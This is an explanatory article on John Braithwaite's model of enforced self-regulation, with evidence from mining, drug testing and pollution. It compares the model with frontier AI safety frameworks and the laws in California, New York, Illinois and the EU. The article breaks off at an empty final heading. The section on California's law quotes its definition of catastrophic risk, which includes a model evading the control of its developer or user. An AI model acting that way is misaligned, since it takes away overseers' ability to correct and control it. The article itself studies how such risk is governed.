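# Enforced self-regulation: Braithwaite's model and frontier AI safety frameworks

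## What is enforced self-regulation, and how is it meant to work?

Enforced self-regulation is a model of business regulation in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them or sends them back, the company's own inspectors check compliance, and the state punishes violations. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed it in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) as a way to control corporate crime. No regulator at the time used the whole model, although American rules on mine-safety plans and drug-testing laboratories already contained parts of it. The model matters again because the companies that build the most capable AI systems write their own safety rules, called frontier safety frameworks, and some laws now require them to follow those rules.

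### The problem Braithwaite saw

Braithwaite began by arguing that governments cannot afford enough inspectors to check every workplace and every company's accounts. He cited the judgment of two other scholars of corporate crime that even doubling enforcement budgets would fall well short. He used the securities industry as an example of how many firms an industry's own inspectors could cover. The National Association of Securities Dealers, working under a 1934 statute, inspected 45% of its members in 1968 for breaches of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. In 1969, the SEC's own staff inspected 5.5% of the dealers who did not belong to the association. The two figures come from different years and don't measure how much each inspection found.

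Company inspectors may also see more once they arrive. At an Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited, inspectors from the American parent company, usually three, came twice a year without warning and stayed for over a week. The government sent one person for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. A quality manager told him about slipping understrength samples into the laboratory's work to catch technicians who recorded every result as full strength. Government inspectors had no legal power to do this. Much of this material comes from interviews, often confidential, with more than 200 senior executives in fifty transnational companies, so readers cannot check the individual stories.

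A company that is able to regulate itself may not always be willing to. Under voluntary self-regulation, it will stop violations that cost it money and some that cost it nothing. It may even give up a short-term gain to show employees that it takes the rules seriously. One drug firm, for example, destroyed a batch that was slightly overstrength, a fault the authorities would probably have missed. But Braithwaite thought that management would commonly ignore the company's own inspectors when they recommended something expensive that brought no such benefit. He wanted to keep these inspectors but stop management from quietly ignoring them.

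### The model, step by step

The law first requires each company to write rules that fit its own circumstances. A company might try to escape liability by writing none, so Braithwaite suggested a heavier penalty for having no rules than for breaking them.

The draft goes to the regulatory agency, and citizens' groups and other interested parties may comment on it. Braithwaite kept public comment in the model although it takes time. He cited American nuclear licensing in 1973, where approval of a construction permit took six months on average if only the applicant took part, and 29 months if an outside party intervened with full standing.

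The agency then either approves ("ratifies") the rules or returns them as too weak. It may not ratify rules that fall below the minimum standards set by the legislature.

The company does the day-to-day enforcement and bears most of its cost. It must set up an internal compliance group, whose inspectors are independent of the managers they check. In a company with several divisions, Braithwaite wanted each division's compliance officer to answer to the head of compliance, who would hire and fire the officers and set their bonuses without any say from the local chief executive.

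The group's power comes from the override report, which the compliance director must send to the agency if the group finds a violation and management refuses to correct it or to discipline those responsible. A director who fails to send it commits a crime. The agency does not see the group's routine reports, because inspectors write less frankly when they expect the government to read their reports. A company therefore keeps the group's findings private as long as it follows its inspectors' advice. The government can still prosecute if it independently discovers a violation that the company hid and never fixed.

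Government inspectors mostly switch from inspecting factories to inspecting the compliance group. They check that it is independent and tough, looking especially at how many violators the company has disciplined and how severely. They also make occasional spot checks on the operating units to see whether the group is catching the violations it should.

The last step is prosecution. A company that breaks its ratified rules commits an offence, even if it still meets the legislature's minimum standards. An American appeals court had already applied this principle to the car maker Chrysler, which had departed from the specifications in its approved emissions certificate. The court upheld the civil penalties even though Chrysler argued that its cars still met the federal limits.

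### How high to set the bar: the coal example

Ratification means little unless the minimum standard has some content, and Braithwaite used coal mining to show how a legislature might provide it. A presidential commission had compared large producers by the number of injuries that caused miners to lose working days per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 full-time workers put in over a year. Westmoreland Coal had a rate of 21 across its 29 underground mines, while United States Steel had a rate of 3 across 28. Five of the twenty largest producers had rates below 6.

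A statute could use those five companies as its standard. The agency would approve a company's rules only if it was satisfied that the rules and the company's enforcement of them would bring the average below 6. Westmoreland would have to show how it meant to cut its rate by more than 70%, while United States Steel could carry on much as before, and neither would have to copy the other's methods.

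The gap between the two companies shows that large firms could achieve a rate below 6 with the technology of the day. It does not prove that better rules produced the lower figure, since the companies' mines may have differed in other ways. The example also depends on a harm that is frequent and easy to count. An agency with years of injury records can judge whether a forecast of 6 is plausible, and it will soon learn if the forecast was wrong.

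Braithwaite suggested other ways a legislature could set the minimum. It could order the agency to accept only rules that promise better safety than existing law guarantees, or to manage its approvals so that deaths and injuries halve by a certain year. For pollution, it could define a level of ecological threat that no company may reach.

Enforced self-regulation does not require every company to meet the same standard, and Braithwaite borrowed an argument for varying standards from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. A firm will comply with a standard if doing so costs less than the expected penalty for defying it, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection. As the standard tightens, the cost of compliance rises steeply while the expected penalty stays roughly the same. The firms that still comply perform better than before, but more firms find it cheaper to risk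 the penalty. Past some point, a stricter standard lowers the performance of the industry as a whole. A firm with a large investment in an old plant will stop complying at a looser standard than a firm that is about to build a new one, so an agency that sets a stricter standard for the second firm can in theory get more protection than any single standard would give. In practice, the agency would have to know each firm's costs, which firms have good reason to exaggerate.

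### Why tailored rules might work better

A rule for a whole economy has to suit both a corner shop and a multinational. Braithwaite thought that legislatures respond with rules that are either very long or too vague to enforce. His example of a vague rule was the requirement, found in many countries, that company accounts be "true and fair". Accountants disagree about what that means, so a defendant can always find an eminent accountant to approve its accounts. If each company had to write its own accounting rules, publish them to investors and follow them, a court would only have to decide whether it had done so.

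Tailored rules should also be quicker to change. Suppose researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer. A universal rule may take years, as each affected industry objects to each draft. Under Braithwaite's model, every company would have to write a stricter rule immediately. The agency would argue at length with companies that wrote weak rules, but the willing companies would already be following their new ones. The agency could also let one firm replace an old quality test with a better method, because an exception for one company sets no precedent for the rest.

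The same flexibility might settle conflicts between regulators. In Australian meat plants, health officials wanted the floors washed often, while safety officials wanted them dry because the workers carried knives. Braithwaite proposed letting each plant work out its own floor-washing rule with its employees, which would take less political effort than getting the two agencies to agree.

Braithwaite also predicted more convictions, because precise rules leave less room for argument over wording and simple ones give company lawyers fewer loopholes. An override report would give the prosecutor written evidence that management knew of the violation and identify insiders worth calling as witnesses. He has since put less weight on punishment. In *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, Braithwaite (2022) found little evidence that deterrent punishment of corporations works,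 and much stronger evidence for detecting offences and responding with a mix of measures that includes punishment. On that view, the internal inspectors and their reports to the agency matter more than the extra convictions.

Most cases would never reach court, because giving in to the compliance director would usually cost less than a public fight. Braithwaite's example was Kepone, a chemical that earned Allied Chemical about $600,000 a year in profit. Unlawfully discharging it into the James River cost the company almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and restitution. Allied's chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite had little doubt that the company would have fixed the problem quickly if an internal group had threatened to go to the environmental regulator. This is a guess, but a reasonable one given the sums involved.

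### Objections, and his replies

Braithwaite spent a good part of his article on objections to his own idea. Some concerned cost, because an agency would have to examine thousands of sets of rules instead of one. He answered that companies would copy large blocks of rules from one another and that junior officials could handle routine approvals. He thought the savings would outweigh the expense, but called this a guess.

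Capture is a more serious worry. An agency that negotiates with companies one at a time may come to serve their interests, and fewer people will be watching. National campaigners will fight a weak national limit on effluent, but they are unlikely to contest one factory's permit. Braithwaite replied that local people sometimes will, if the factory discharges into the water where they fish. He also relied on minimum standards, which are debated nationally and limit what an agency can concede to any one company. But if the legislature writes those standards vaguely, the agency and the company are left to settle the matter between themselves.

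Companies might also write rules that let them evade the spirit of the law. Their lawyers would examine every clause more carefully than any civil servant could, and the agency would approve some provisions without seeing what they allowed. Braithwaite conceded that there "can be no satisfactory answer" to this problem. He could reply only that business finds ways around every system of control and already influences the rules that governments write. A former head of the American drug makers' association had boasted that, of 60 proposed regulations on which it had commented, at least a third never appeared in final form, and that every one adopted a significant part of its suggestions. Braithwaite suspected that simple rules written by companies would be no easier to evade than complicated rules written by governments, but he left the question to future research.

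Readers of Braithwaite's early drafts were most troubled that nobody can guarantee the independence of people on the company's payroll. These people may be loyal to the company, or management may pressure them. His remedies were mostly organisational. The head of compliance should report to the chief executive or a board committee, not to someone like a marketing manager with an impatient customer. In some American drug companies, only the president could overrule the quality director's verdict on a batch, and only in writing, which few presidents would risk for one batch. Compliance directors could sign a quarterly declaration that the company had either corrected or reported every violation they had found. The threat of prosecution for staying silent backed all these measures.

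Braithwaite admitted that managers would still find ways to make life miserable for inspectors they disliked, by refusing travel or moving staff around. But he had also seen many drug companies in which tough compliance groups often won their battles with executives who put profit first. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from an industry in which a bad batch brings lawsuits and angry customers, so companies have their own reasons to want strict inspectors. We can learn less from it about harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

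### Where the model stops

Braithwaite wanted some rules set nationally rather than company by company. He argued that the maximum level of coal dust in a mine should be national and non-negotiable, and that a mine that could not meet it should close. His reasons were that insurers and epidemiologists have a stake in the limit, as well as owners and miners, and that the danger of cosy local deals was too great.

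The government would still need its own inspectors. They would have to keep directly inspecting small firms, which cannot support an independent compliance group, and operators who deliberately work on the edge of the law. Large companies would also need some direct inspection to keep their internal inspectors alert. Braithwaite described the scheme as moving public money from inspecting factories to auditing compliance groups, without increasing the total. He left many questions open, including how to set penalties, how to treat intent, and whether the scheme would survive a constitutional challenge.

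### Related terms

Writers use several other names for arrangements between the state and self-regulating companies, but not consistently. The arrangements differ mainly in who writes the rules and what the state does afterwards.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-regulation | A company or its industry | Attaches no legal penalty to a breach |
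| Co-regulation | Industry and government together, usually for a whole industry | Shares the work of writing or enforcing the rules |
| Enforced self-regulation | Each company | Ratifies the rules, audits the internal compliance group, punishes violations |
| Meta-regulation | Companies, for their own conduct | Oversees internal controls more than individual acts |
| Management-based regulation | Each company, as a plan for a given risk | Requires the company to plan for and manage the risk, without prescribing the technical means |

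Ian Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, illustrated co-regulation with an Australian code for supermarket checkouts. The retailers' association negotiated the code with the competition regulator and consumer groups. It entitled shoppers to an item free if the checkout charged the wrong price for it. This single code covered the whole trade, whereas under enforced self-regulation each chain would have written its own.

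Meta-regulation is the loosest of the terms. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, defined it as deliberate efforts to induce firms to create their own internal regulations, and noted that some writers call this management-based regulation. According to *What is meta-regulation?*, a web page accompanying a book on the subject, the term is probably best known for an arrangement in which a business develops its own rules or approach and submits this to the regulator for approval. In that sense, enforced self-regulation is a demanding form of meta-regulation because it adds override reports and criminal liability.

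It is still useful to have a separate name for laws that require a company to write a plan but do not necessarily require a regulator to approve it. Under American oil-spill rules of the period, for example, a company that stored oil had to write a spill-prevention plan and have a professional engineer certify it, but the environmental regulator read the plan only if a spill occurred. Departing from the plan could cost the company $5,000 a day. The state therefore enforced the company's rules even though no official had judged whether they were strict enough.

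### The 1992 revision

*Responsive Regulation* reprinted an expanded version of the 1982 article but gave the model a more modest role. Ayres and Braithwaite put it on the second level of a pyramid of strategies, and did not claim it was the best approach or even a desirable one in most circumstances. At the base is self-regulation, which costs taxpayers and industry least. If an industry abuses that freedom, the state moves up to enforced self-regulation, then to direct regulation where officials can choose whether to punish, and finally to direct regulation where punishment is automatic. The visible threat of the upper levels is supposed to keep most industries near the bottom. A second pyramid, for individual firms, rises from persuasion through warning letters and fines to criminal prosecution and loss of the firm's licence.

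The book also changed the model. In 1982 Braithwaite had suggested including worker or union representatives in the compliance group for workplace safety. The book extended the idea to public interest groups in general, which would learn of override reports and, where feasible, sit on the internal inspection group. Companies would also not always have to write their own rules. An agency could publish default rules and let a company propose replacements. If the defaults were strict enough to be unwelcome, companies would have a reason to bargain, and they would have to justify any change.

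Ayres and Braithwaite added an objection missing from the original, that government inspectors are sometimes more efficient. Inspectors who move from one nursing home to the next can carry good ideas with them, which a home's own staff cannot do. They were also warier of criminal penalties, citing severe constitutional and moral objections to letting private firms in effect decide what people can go to prison for. In their final chapter, they wrote that enforced self-regulation is likely to be worthwhile only where regulators or public interest groups can cheaply verify that it is working.

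## What does the evidence from mining and pharmaceuticals show?

Braithwaite divided enforced self-regulation into two elements. The state enforces rules that companies have written, and the law requires companies to police those rules themselves under official supervision. In 1982 he found each element in several industries, but no scheme that combined them. American coal mining was his most developed example of the state enforcing company-written rules. For supervised self-policing he relied mainly on American drug-testing laboratories, where the government had written the rules.

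### Mine plans and petitions

Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, a mine operator or the miners' representative could ask the government to replace a national safety standard with a different one for that mine. The government could agree if the alternative would protect the miners at least as well, or if the national standard would make that mine less safe. By 1982 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, had granted about 600 of these petitions. Each took roughly three person-days to investigate and approve. The agency had fined only a few companies for breaking a substituted standard. Officials credited the companies' commitment to rules they had asked for, which may be right, but fines could also have been rare because inspectors seldom checked the substituted standards.

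Operators also wrote plans for roof support, ventilation and dust control, and sent them to MSHA for approval. The roof plans were especially important because roof falls were the leading cause of fatal mine accidents. The regulations set separate criteria for each common method of support, such as roof bolts. A company could propose its own method if it satisfied MSHA's district manager that miners would be no less safe. Officials therefore had a benchmark for judging unfamiliar plans.

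Approval was slow when the system began. By 1982, officials said, most plans took only a couple of person-days to approve, though a novel one could take up to thirty. About 90% of dust-control plans were agency questionnaires that the company filled in. Braithwaite took these figures as evidence that ratification need not overwhelm an agency. But they also suggest that approval was quick partly because companies were filling in forms and doing little to tailor their own rules.

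Quick approval can also be dangerous. Airlines had to write operating procedures for each new route, including altitude and survival equipment, and get them approved by the national aviation authority. Braithwaite expected officials to approve a New York–London route routinely but study an unusual one with great care. He thought a failure to study an Antarctic route carefully was partly responsible for the crash of an Air New Zealand plane there with 257 people aboard.

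Breaking an approved mine plan could lead to prison. At a Vanhoose Coal Company mine in Kentucky, failure to follow the roof plan caused a roof fall that killed one miner and injured another. A court sentenced a mine official to 60 days' imprisonment. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and the government had approved. Prosecutors had won several other convictions since December 1979 that were based partly on departures from roof plans. The four cases Braithwaite listed all ended in pleas, so they probably did not test whether the constitution allows this kind of punishment.

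Mines had a limited form of self-policing as well. Before each shift, a designated miner, called an examiner, checked the working areas for hazards and recorded them in a book that federal inspectors could read. The inspectors cited a recorded violation only if the company had not yet corrected it. Braithwaite told sceptics to read these books at any American coal mine, where they would see that examiners regularly recorded serious violations. He conceded that examiners undoubtedly left some out, and he knew of none the government had prosecuted for it.

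### Quality assurance in drug companies

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules in 1978, after allegations that drug companies had replaced animals that became unhealthy during tests. The rules required every drug-testing laboratory to have a quality assurance unit to check its compliance. The unit had to send regular reports to the company's management and the director of each study. The company committed an offence if its management did not know about a violation that the unit had discovered. This gave companies a reason to stop junior staff from filtering out bad news before it reached management.

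Companies objected to letting the FDA read the units' findings because consumer groups could then obtain them under freedom-of-information law, and staff who expected outsiders to read their reports would write less frankly. The FDA accepted this argument and adopted a policy that its inspectors would not ask for the findings or for records of the corrections the units had recommended. Inspectors still checked whether the units had effective systems, and a court could still order a company to disclose a report.

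The policy protected candour, but it also meant that a manager could read about a violation and do nothing, knowing that no inspector would routinely ask for the report. Braithwaite designed the override report to close this gap.

Braithwaite's evidence that company inspectors could outperform the government's came mostly from drug factories. At the Australian plant described earlier, company inspectors spent at least thirty person-days a year on unannounced visits, compared with one for government inspectors. Company inspectors also tended to have better training and more access. One American executive said that his company told its staff to answer only the questions FDA inspectors asked, but that its own compliance staff could ask anyone anything.

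Insiders could also check a suspicion quietly. One medical director suspected that a scientist had run only 10 of the 100 trials required for a drug and made up the other 90. The director could check how many animals had left the store and how much of the drug the scientist had used, without alerting him. A government inspector would have found this almost impossible.

Official reactions could discourage a company from looking hard for problems in its own products. In 1979 SmithKline found contaminants in two of its nasal sprays, recalled 1.2 million bottles and treated the employee who had discovered the problem as something of a hero. Its executives told Braithwaite that they were terribly discouraged when an FDA press release gave the impression that the agency had found the fault and forced the recall.

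### The limits of the early evidence

Most of these stories come from Braithwaite's interviews with executives and officials. *The Underbelly of the Drug Industry*, Mokhiber's review of Braithwaite's 1984 book on drug companies, reports that he interviewed 131 executives from 32 corporations in five countries for the book. Interviews on this scale are a good way to learn how compliance groups work and who can overrule them, but they are much weaker evidence that the groups reduce harm. Executives had an interest in praising their own controls, and mine officials in describing their approval system as efficient. Braithwaite did not compare injuries or drug defects under these schemes with those under another form of regulation.

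Braithwaite found the travelling teams of inspectors in "a number of the more reputable companies", so the thirty-to-one comparison may not hold for the rest of the industry. Mokhiber recounts that the same book documented bribery, unsafe manufacturing and fraud in safety testing. Two competitors found that the anti-cholesterol drug MER/29 was dangerous and warned its maker, Richardson-Merrell, which ignored them.

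Braithwaite presented his examples as material for later research, but one promising source of evidence did not last long. The American workplace-safety agency had approved monthly inspections by workers and managers at a Bechtel nuclear plant in California as an alternative to its own inspections. Management had to explain why it rejected any of the team's recommendations, which made the arrangement a weaker version of the override report. The agency experimented with self-regulation between 1982 and 1984 but, as Ayres and Braithwaite reported, never expanded the experiments into programmes.

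### Approved plans at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. It was the deadliest American coal-mine disaster in nearly 40 years. MSHA had approved the roof and ventilation plans of the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The official inquiries show what can happen to such plans when a company does not want to follow them.

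MSHA's investigators concluded that the company had broken both plans. The roof plan required two rows of extra supports in a passage at the end of the coal face, but the company had installed only one. The roof fell and restricted the airflow, which let methane build up. A cutting machine with worn bits and missing water sprays probably ignited the gas. The methane explosion was small, but it set off coal dust that the company had let build up throughout the mine without adding enough powdered rock to stop it from burning. The company might have prevented the disaster by following the roof plan more closely, or by following ordinary rules about dust and machinery.

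An internal review by MSHA (2012) examined how the agency had handled the mine over the previous 18 months. The district office had approved 37 supplements to the ventilation plan and denied 24, almost 40% of those it decided, so it was not approving proposals automatically. But Massey had submitted poor plans, and the reviewers found that its engineers had apparently depended on the agency's specialists to correct them. Braithwaite had hoped that companies would instead use their superior knowledge to write better rules than officials could.

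The officials missed some of the flaws in the plans. The roof plan did not ensure that the coal pillars were stable enough to keep some of the airways open. Headquarters had told the district to obtain and check the company's stability calculations, but the district only asked the company to show that it could do them. The ventilation plan omitted the measures that agency engineers had recommended to reduce the danger after methane poured through cracks in the mine floor in 2004. By 2009 the managers who knew about the incident had left, and the plan reviewers' files did not contain the engineers' reports.

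Inspectors did not catch the breach of the roof plan either. They inspected the passage four times after MSHA approved the requirement for extra supports, but never cited the mine for the missing row. The lead inspectors at the mine had between 13 and 52 months' experience with the agency. Staff shortages had also forced specialists to help with routine inspections instead of doing their own jobs.

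The company undermined its own self-policing. MSHA found that the company kept a second set of books, for production and maintenance, which listed hazards it had left out of the examination books that inspectors and miners could see. Staff on the surface warned those underground when inspectors arrived. Miners testified that managers had threatened people who delayed production for safety reasons. MSHA's anonymous hotline received no complaint about conditions underground for about four years.

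Even so, the official examination books contained useful warnings. MSHA's reviewers found hundreds of entries from the four months before the explosion that showed how long hazards had gone uncorrected, but inspectors did not use them effectively. The agency was not lenient in other respects, as its inspectors had cited 684 violations in 18 months and it had proposed more than $1.3 million in penalties. But the district lacked the resources for six special investigations into whether managers had knowingly broken the rules.

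MSHA later issued a $10 million fine. EHS Today's *MSHA Says Corporate Culture Led to Upper Big Branch Mine Explosion* reported that the violations included failure to follow the approved roof and ventilation plans. The state did enforce the company's own rules, but only after 29 people had died.

Massey blamed MSHA, claiming that changes the agency had ordered to the ventilation plan had made matters worse. According to the Associated Press (2011), independent investigators found no evidence for this and no record that Massey had complained to the agency. The dispute still illustrates a drawback of ratification, since a company can try to put some of the blame for its rules on the agency that reviewed and corrected them.

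MSHA wrote both the accident report and the internal review, although the reviewers had no current enforcement duties in the district. The reviewers found no evidence that the agency's failings had caused the explosion. An outsider may doubt that conclusion, but the agency's account of its failings is credible because it had no obvious reason to invent them. We cannot infer from a single disaster how many accidents approved plans have prevented elsewhere.

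### Why the same rules worked better at some mines

Comparisons between mines give a better idea of how company rules work in ordinary conditions. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) studied 13 Australian mines belonging to two companies. They interviewed 151 managers and workers at the mines and 12 people in corporate management. One company, which they called Minerals Inc, had introduced common safety standards and audits for all its mines about seven years earlier. They ranked five of its mines using five years of injury figures and audit scores, and the best performed about twice as well as the worst. The spread was similar among the other company's eight mines, where managers were only beginning to introduce common standards.

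Minerals Inc's overall safety record had improved, so its system may well have helped. But the system worked poorly where workers did not trust their managers. Some feared punishment for reporting incidents, and others thought the procedures existed mainly to protect management. The lowest-ranking managers underground had usually risen from the crews they supervised and did not want to police their friends. They also doubted their superiors would support them if they stopped work for safety reasons.

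Many people complied only on paper. At one mine, workers had to complete a safety card at the start of each shift and before each new job. They admitted that they commonly took home a week's worth of cards and filled them in beforehand. An auditor who looked only at the cards might have concluded that the system was working well.

At the safest mines, managers replied to workers' complaints, supported junior supervisors and gave workers a say in safety measures. One mine manager won respect by shutting down production, at great expense, to deal with a safety problem. Gunningham and Sinclair warned that heavy surveillance and auditing can increase mistrust. This is a concern for Braithwaite's model, which relies on internal inspectors to watch employees and recommend discipline. A tough compliance group may find more violations but also make workers less willing to report them.

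The study has limits. The companies helped choose the mines, and good safety may produce trust as well as result from it. Also, no regulator had ratified the standards that Minerals Inc's headquarters wrote.

Government inspectors face a similar difficulty. A companion study, *Regulation and the role of trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009), looked at mining in New South Wales, where the inspectorate abandoned its policy of advice and persuasion after a disaster and became much tougher. The fieldwork suggested that the old approach could lead to capture, but that the new one could be just as counterproductive.

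### Measured effects on pollution

Studies of pollution use larger datasets and report more encouraging results. In the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturers to review how they used toxic chemicals and to develop their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those subject to these laws with the rest. Toxic releases fell more at the plants that had to plan, and these plants were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that state and federal pollution-prevention programmes can affect releases.

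Unlike Braithwaite's interviews, Bennear's study has a comparison group and measures an outcome. The laws she studied are a form of management-based regulation, so the study does not test Braithwaite's full model. Her results support requiring companies to plan, but they do not show how much an agency adds by approving the plans, or whether override reports would help. The plants also reported the release figures themselves.

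*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that organisations with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. The paper concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

### When the model is likely to work

The companies that most need controlling are therefore likely to be the worst at controlling themselves. Braithwaite wanted agencies to spend less on companies with effective internal systems and concentrate on those that "play fast and loose". Upper Big Branch suggests that finding those companies may be easier than acting against them. MSHA knew that the mine was among the worst in the country, but it did not make good use of its stronger powers. A computer error, for instance, kept MSHA from considering the mine for special action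 over its pattern of violations.

The agency also needs people who can judge a company's plan, remember why each provision is there and check the plan against conditions on site. This work is easiest for familiar technology, such as roof bolts, because officials can compare a proposal with established methods. Novel plans take much longer to assess, and the agency may have to keep its experts even if it does fewer routine inspections.

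None of these schemes tested the override report. It might have helped at Upper Big Branch, where management had left uncorrected many hazards recorded in the books. But frightened miners did not use an anonymous hotline, and a compliance director might also have stayed silent. Braithwaite's director would at least have faced prosecution for silence and would not have depended on the mine's managers for a job, but it is hard to know whether this would have been enough to make the director report.

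Finally, an agency can judge a company's rules by their results only if the harm occurs often enough to measure. If a plant releases toxic chemicals every year, the agency can see whether the plant's plan is reducing them. A mine can go for years without an explosion while dust builds up and supports are missing, so a clean record is weak evidence that the risk of a disaster is low. To judge whether the mine's rules are working, the agency has to check for dust and missing supports itself.

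## How closely do AI safety frameworks and the laws behind them fit the model?

In a frontier safety framework, an AI company explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. The company names specific dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, sets thresholds for deciding when a model has become capable of serious harm, and commits to safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first such policy that September, and METR later counted twelve developers with one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American AI companies promised world leaders they would keep to their frameworks, as Model Republic's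 *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts. No law punished a company for breaking that promise, so the frameworks were still voluntary self-regulation.

### From promises to law

The California Legislature changed this with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which came into force in January 2026. It requires every "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework. These developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

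The framework must deal with catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

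When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

The law already applies to some companies. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, using data up to 2025, counted three models that met the law's thresholds, from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. Newer models have probably raised that number. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimated that the law covers about five to eight companies.

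The New York State Legislature copied most of California's text into its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services make further rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

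Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that adds an annual audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that no other state requires one. The duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor both begin in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The European Union started with general duties. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety and security framework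 and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

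### The laws against the model

Writers on AI policy already use ideas close to Braithwaite's. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) described the companies' voluntary safety work as a form of self-regulation, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) cited scholarship on meta-regulation. But no established literature appears to apply his 1982 model to frontier safety frameworks by name, so the comparison has to rest on the texts themselves.

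| Element of the model | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled writing | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for companies that sign the Code |
| Public comment on draft rules | None required | On the Code, but not on each framework |
| Minimum standards | Ten subjects to cover, with no required level of safety | Duties to assess and reduce risk, with detail in the Code |
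| Ratification | None | Of the Code, but not of each framework |
| Independent compliance group | Company describes its own internal governance | Code asks for internal risk oversight and assurance |
| Override report | None; California and Illinois protect whistleblowers | None; EU law protects whistleblowers |
| Outside audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
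| Punishment for breaking own rules | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | Indirect, through fines for breaching the Act |

The state laws come closest to Braithwaite's model in punishing a company for breaking its own rules. A large developer can owe a penalty for departing from its framework even if nobody was hurt and a weaker framework would have been legal. An American court earlier applied the same principle to Chrysler's emissions certificate.

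The penalties are small, however. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that has to write a framework. Braithwaite accepted that a firm will comply only if compliance costs less than the expected penalty, and delaying a major model by a week could easily cost more than $1 million. Bad publicity may deter these companies more than the fine does. The penalties are also civil, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

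The laws are much weaker on minimum standards. California lists ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, and requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each one. The company chooses the thresholds and the safeguards. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) observed that an earlier version of the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards", and the legislature did not add any before passing the bill. New York asks for a detailed account of how the company "handles" the same subjects. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, thought this wording might signal a slightly greater expectation of action, but noted that neither law explicitly requires a specific test.

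Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) argues that if companies can define safety on their own terms, "there are no standards". This goes a little too far, because a company that publishes a specific threshold must then respect it. But a broken promise is easier to prove when the promise is precise, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to write vaguely. In Braithwaite's model, the agency would send a vague draft back.

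No state official has to approve a framework. A Californian developer only has to post it online, and New York's office may decide later whether to ask for a copy. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement has to list owners, addresses and contacts, not safety rules. The mine-safety agency, by contrast, often rejected proposed changes to the ventilation plan at Upper Big Branch.

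A Californian company can also change its framework without permission, so if it expects to break a rule, it can loosen the rule first. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. Braithwaite wanted companies to be able to update their rules quickly, but he expected the agency to judge the new version.

The EU comes closer to ratification. The Commission has assessed the Code as an adequate way to comply with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. This resembles the default rules that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed in 1992. But the Code is a form of co-regulation, because the same text applies to every company that signs it. Each company's own framework takes effect without approval. The AI Office can object to a weak framework afterwards, and the Commission's new powers give companies a reason to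 act on its objections.

The Illinois audit partly replaces the missing inspectors. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework was good enough. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. Braithwaite wanted government inspectors to ask much the same questions about an internal compliance group. In Illinois, a private firm chosen and paid by the developer will ask them, and the state will receive a redacted report.

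### Who plays the compliance director?

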